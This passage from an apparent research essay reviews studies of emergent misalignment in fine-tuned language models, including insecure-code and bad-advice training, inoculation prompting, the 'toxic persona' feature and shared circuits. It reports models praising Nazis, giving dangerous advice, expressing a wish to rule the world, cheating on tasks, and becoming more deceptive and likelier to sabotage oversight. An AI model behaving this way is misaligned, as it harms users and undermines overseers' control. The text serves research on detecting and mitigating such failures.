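Emergent misalignment does not depend on safety training either. Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but that evidence is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a programming task. Some answers, such as code that displays "join my cult", could count either as insecure code or as emergent misalignment.

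### The known conditions

Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. They also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning on popular ones. "Narrow harmful data" is therefore a poor description of the cause, because it excludes unpopular tastes and includes jailbreak data, which did not cause the same broad misalignment.

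**Format.** Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as requests for advice or as programming tasks. Changing the format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 percent on average, and the advice format had the stronger effect. Betley and colleagues also found that asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate of misalignment in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected because of how the researchers had asked the questions.

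Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps during fine-tuning. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from models trained on secure code. By then the two groups already differed in the code they wrote, and both differences kept growing. Stopping early would therefore not reliably teach the narrow task without also causing broad misalignment.

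Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out when testing the model. This method, which they call *inoculation*, greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of cheating on tasks. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour did not reduce misalignment. They think the instruction makes the replies less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. They also think the teaching control worked this way.

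Wang and colleagues mixed harmless and harmful examples and found mild misalignment once 75 percent of the code was insecure, or once 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such thresholds depend on the test. They asked the eight questions with the usual wording and again with wording that resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

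| Model | Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o | insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0 | 0.41 |
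| GPT-4.1 | insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

Inoculation has the same weakness. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt resembled the one used in training, and sometimes when it meant the opposite. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler, with an inoculation prompt about role-playing. A harmless prompt that also mentioned role-playing brought this behaviour back in 0 to 90 percent of answers, depending on the random seed used in training.

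### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

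Very small changes to a question can matter just as much. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions, in 200 ways. The answers' average harm score, on the 100-point scale, varied by 51 to 74 points across these additions, depending on the model. The proviso on this generalisation is indefinite, because no one would have thought to list "no stray tokens at the end of the question" among the conditions.

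Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to requests that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They measured this distance for 822 real user requests, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Without fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07.

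These correlations probably overstate how predictable a single answer is. Li and colleagues averaged requests in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed to predict the effect of stray tokens. A direction fitted to harm scores did better, but fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot be used to forecast how fine-tuning will affect a new model.

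Other studies support the general idea. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations before fine-tuning partly predict the scores afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the bad behaviour of inoculated models returns most strongly with prompts whose activations resemble those of the training context.

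Many of the exceptions therefore occur within one model and depend on how a question relates to the training data. Explaining them does not require Fodor's account. The concept of distance from the training data also applies to all six of Li and colleagues' models, whatever their internal differences.

### One mechanism within a model

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that different fine-tunes of one model become misaligned along nearly the same direction, which they found by comparing average activations. According to Li and colleagues, the directions from different fine-tunes mostly had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction taken from one fine-tune could be used to reduce misalignment in others.

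To find more specific features in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and searched for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They called the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

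Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the features of characters who would give such answers, and that these features also affect other behaviour. References to taking on a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained by reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation.

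Misalignment from different fine-tuning datasets may also depend on some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads by contribution to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the outputs of a version's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for financial advice and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports advice. Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect. The remaining misalignment, especially in the medical version, suggests that other components also contribute.

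All three datasets consist of bad advice in a similar format, and Li and colleagues found that a shared direction may depend on this similarity. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the version fine-tuned on medical advice, ablating the medical-advice direction reduced misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, whereas ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

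This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same feature is active after training on code and on advice. The two results come from different models, but both could also be true of one model. A direction found by comparing averages includes everything that fine-tuning changed, such as the style of the answers, so two fine-tuned models could share a feature even if their overall directions differ. Testing this would require searching for shared features in the models Li and colleagues trained.

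Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation. In fine-tuned models, the harm of answers decreased with distance from the insecure-code data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they told ordinary models to act evil, harm did not consistently decrease with distance, and the average correlation was −0.08. However, the correlation for prompted models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's was about the same after fine-tuning (−0.65). The result counts against a persona that is equally active whatever the question, but it doesn't rule out one that depends on context, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own findings.

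### One mechanism across architectures

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on insecure code. Syed measured how often the models included code or insecure programming patterns in their answers to 115 questions that did not ask for code. Each model did so four times before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the totals ranged from 43 for Gemma to 76 for Qwen.

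Within each model, subtracting the direction that separated its activations before and after fine-tuning removed 21 to 51 of these answers. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, except in Gemma, where the result was borderline. Syed then used fitted linear maps to transfer directions between model families. In six of the 12 pairs, this removed 13 to 46 of the unwanted answers, but random or perpendicular directions did about as well. The improvement therefore shows that the target model is sensitive to disturbance, but it doesn't show that the two families share a mechanism.

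Even a successful transfer would have been limited evidence about misalignment, because Syed counted unwanted code rather than harmful intentions or advice. A harmless answer to a history question would count if it contained a line of Python.

The evidence for shared mechanisms thus comes from different fine-tunes of the same model, mostly on data in similar formats. These studies do not show that the same mechanism causes the behaviour in different architectures, although the behaviour appears in several model families and in at least one hybrid.

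### Whether "misaligned" names one kind of behaviour

In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues call the term "misalignment" straightforward because their models' outputs clearly conflict with human values. But outputs can conflict with human values in many different ways, such as praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and a wish to rule the world. The judge gives these the same kind of score, which is not enough to make them one functional category.

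Researchers also differ on what counts as misaligned. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent to harm or control humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere desire for more power. Judge models add some uncertainty too. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated at 0.61 with their judge model's, so the two sets shared about 37 percent of their variance.

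Different kinds of bad behaviour can also occur separately, which is a more serious reason for doubt. Jailbreak-tuned models comply with harmful requests but answer innocent questions normally. Models trained on insecure code usually refuse harmful requests but may give misaligned answers to innocent questions. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0 percent on their main test of misalignment, yet had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

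Separate tests for each kind of misalignment revealed a different profile for each dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The internal features also differed in their effects. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce false statements.

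A single rate hides these differences because it is a weighted average of the kind Sober described. In an invented example, one model gives harmful answers to 40 percent of health questions and no questions about power, while another gives them to 40 percent of questions about power and no health questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models would score 20 percent. On Wang and colleagues' main test, where 22.7 percent of questions are about health and 11.4 percent are about power, the first would give harmful answers to about 9 percent of all questions and the second to about 5 percent.

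On the other hand, if these behaviours had nothing in common, training on insecure code should not have produced so many of them at once. The toxic-persona feature was also active in misaligned models with different profiles. At least in GPT-4o, "misaligned" is therefore probably more than a shared label like "jade". It seems to cover several behaviours that partly depend on the same features and often, but not always, occur together.

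The category can therefore be projectible for some purposes only. The evidence covers enough models and datasets that we can reasonably expect an untested chat model to give more harmful answers after fine-tuning on bad advice, particularly to requests that resemble the training data. It is not enough to predict the rate of harmful answers or which harms will be most common, or to show that a direction found in another model would correct the problem. A new model that gives no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions may still be affected, as GPT-4o was when four fifths of its fine-tuning examples were harmless.
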